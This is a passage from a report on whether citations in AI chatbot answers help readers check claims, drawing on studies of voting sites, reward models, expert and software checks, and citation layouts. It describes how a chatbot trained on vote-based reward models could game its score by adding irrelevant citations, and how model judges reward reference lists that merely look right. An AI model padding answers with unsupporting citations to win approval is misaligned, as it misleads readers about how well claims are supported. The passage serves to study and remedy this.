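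Voters favoured answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). Between two otherwise equal answers, one that led by one unit on the study's normalised citation scale would win about 55% of the time. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Voters favoured irrelevant citations (0.273) almost as much as supporting ones (0.285). They also slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia and favoured those that cited community blogs and social media.

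These are correlations, and longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations. The judge's errors could also have narrowed the gap, since some citations it labeled irrelevant may have supported their claims. Still, the number of citations is a poor guide to quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant correlation between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 ranked second for citing and fifth for accuracy. A reader couldn't have picked out the accurate chatbots by counting links, though six systems are too few to rule out a relationship.

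Developers often train models on votes like these. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model trained on the Search Arena votes would reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones. Supporting pages are harder to find, so the chatbot could raise its score more easily by adding links to pages on the same topic. Training would then increase the number of citations without making the answers better supported.

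No study here shows that this has happened in a commercial product, but Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations support claims. If a developer has software open each cited page and deducts points for irrelevant citations, the developer removes most of the incentive to add them.

### Checks by specialists and software

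Low checking rates matter less when a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of readers open the cited page, half of those notice an error, and a tenth of those report it. An error that a million people see then produces about 500 reports. Such reports work well for a Wikipedia article, because everyone reads the same text and an editor can correct it. They work much less well for a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each user, so there may be no other reader to catch the error.

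Outsiders can also check many answers at once. Oumi could test whether Google's links supported its answers, and Lily Ray could count how often AI Overviews cited companies' rankings of themselves, only because the answers had links. Such audits benefit even users who never click, provided the company acts on the findings. Nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce the errors that reach users.

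There is better evidence that specialists pay attention to what citations contain. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting site for scientific questions, where 102 researchers, each with at least two publications, cast a total of 20,832 votes after an hour of training. The number of citations had little effect on their votes (a coefficient of 0.039). Supporting citations raised an answer's score by 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it by 0.154. A reward model trained on these votes would penalise irrelevant citations, which Search Arena's voters rewarded.

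Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because both systems in each SciArena contest worked from the same retrieved papers and software put their answers in the same format. The votes also don't show how often the researchers opened a paper. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another platform for scientific answers, where answers with more citations consistently scored higher. General education doesn't seem to be enough either, since it made no detectable difference to checking in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

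Software can check citations for readers, but only if it can open the cited pages. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared experts with four language models that judged answers without access to the sources. In one set of 169 comparisons, experts marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, but the models showed no such penalty. The researchers then tampered with the reference lists and found that the models responded mostly to whether a list looked right. Scrambling the words in titles or changing publication years made the models 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the models.

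Links also make later correction possible. When a journal retracts a paper, software can find every saved report that cites it and warn the owner, which it can't do for a report without citations. Wikipedia has been slow to correct citations of retracted papers, which shows that somebody has to build and run such a system. A company could do this for reports its users have saved, but a reader who has closed the chat and remembers only the answer won't get the warning.

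### Putting the evidence beside the claim

People check much more when the evidence is already in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which participants could open the documents in the same window as the claim. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. They judged the AI's output successfully whether or not the system explained it in writing. Their task was to check claims, so people with other things to do would open fewer documents. But the students who judged accuracy with ordinary chatbots had a similar task and clicked far less.

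*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested smaller changes. In the study, 372 people each wrote a short argumentative essay with the help of a chatbot, using one of four layouts. Every layout showed each source's title, website and a short extract, and participants could click through to read the source. Participants saw about 26 citations on average.

| Layout | Where the extract appears | Times a participant opened a source | Total time reading sources |
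|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | Over the citation, when the mouse rests on it | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence that cites the source | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

In every layout, participants opened fewer than one source on average per question they asked the chatbot, even though they had to cite at least four. Easily visible extracts seem to have partly replaced opening the page. Reading only the extract saves time when it contains the evidence, but someone who read only an extract from a bixonimania abstract would have missed the hoax.

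The layouts had no significant effect on trust. A language model also scored the essays for critical thinking. With few citations, the group with the sidebar, the layout closest to a quoted passage beside each claim, scored lower than the group with the collapsible list. The sidebar group's scores improved as the number of citations grew, and based on the published coefficients, the two groups would score equally at roughly 20 citations. A sidebar may therefore suit a long research report better than a quick answer.

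Visible sources can also persuade people. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four citation layouts with a version without sources and found that only the sidebar layout increased participants' agreement with claims about the topic. This is good if the claims are true and the extracts are representative, but if the agent has picked only pages that support its claims, a better display makes a one-sided selection more convincing.

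One remedy is to display contradicting evidence as well. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface that groups extracts beside each claim by whether they support or contradict it, with contradictions in red. Another remedy is to have software point out errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool for claims about data that highlights supporting records in blue and inconsistencies in red. In its first experiment, citations tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate, a benefit that studies of misplaced trust can overlook. In its second experiment, four of the ten statements contained errors. Tests of citation layouts need known errors like these to distinguish layouts that help readers check claims from those that raise trust in true and false claims alike.
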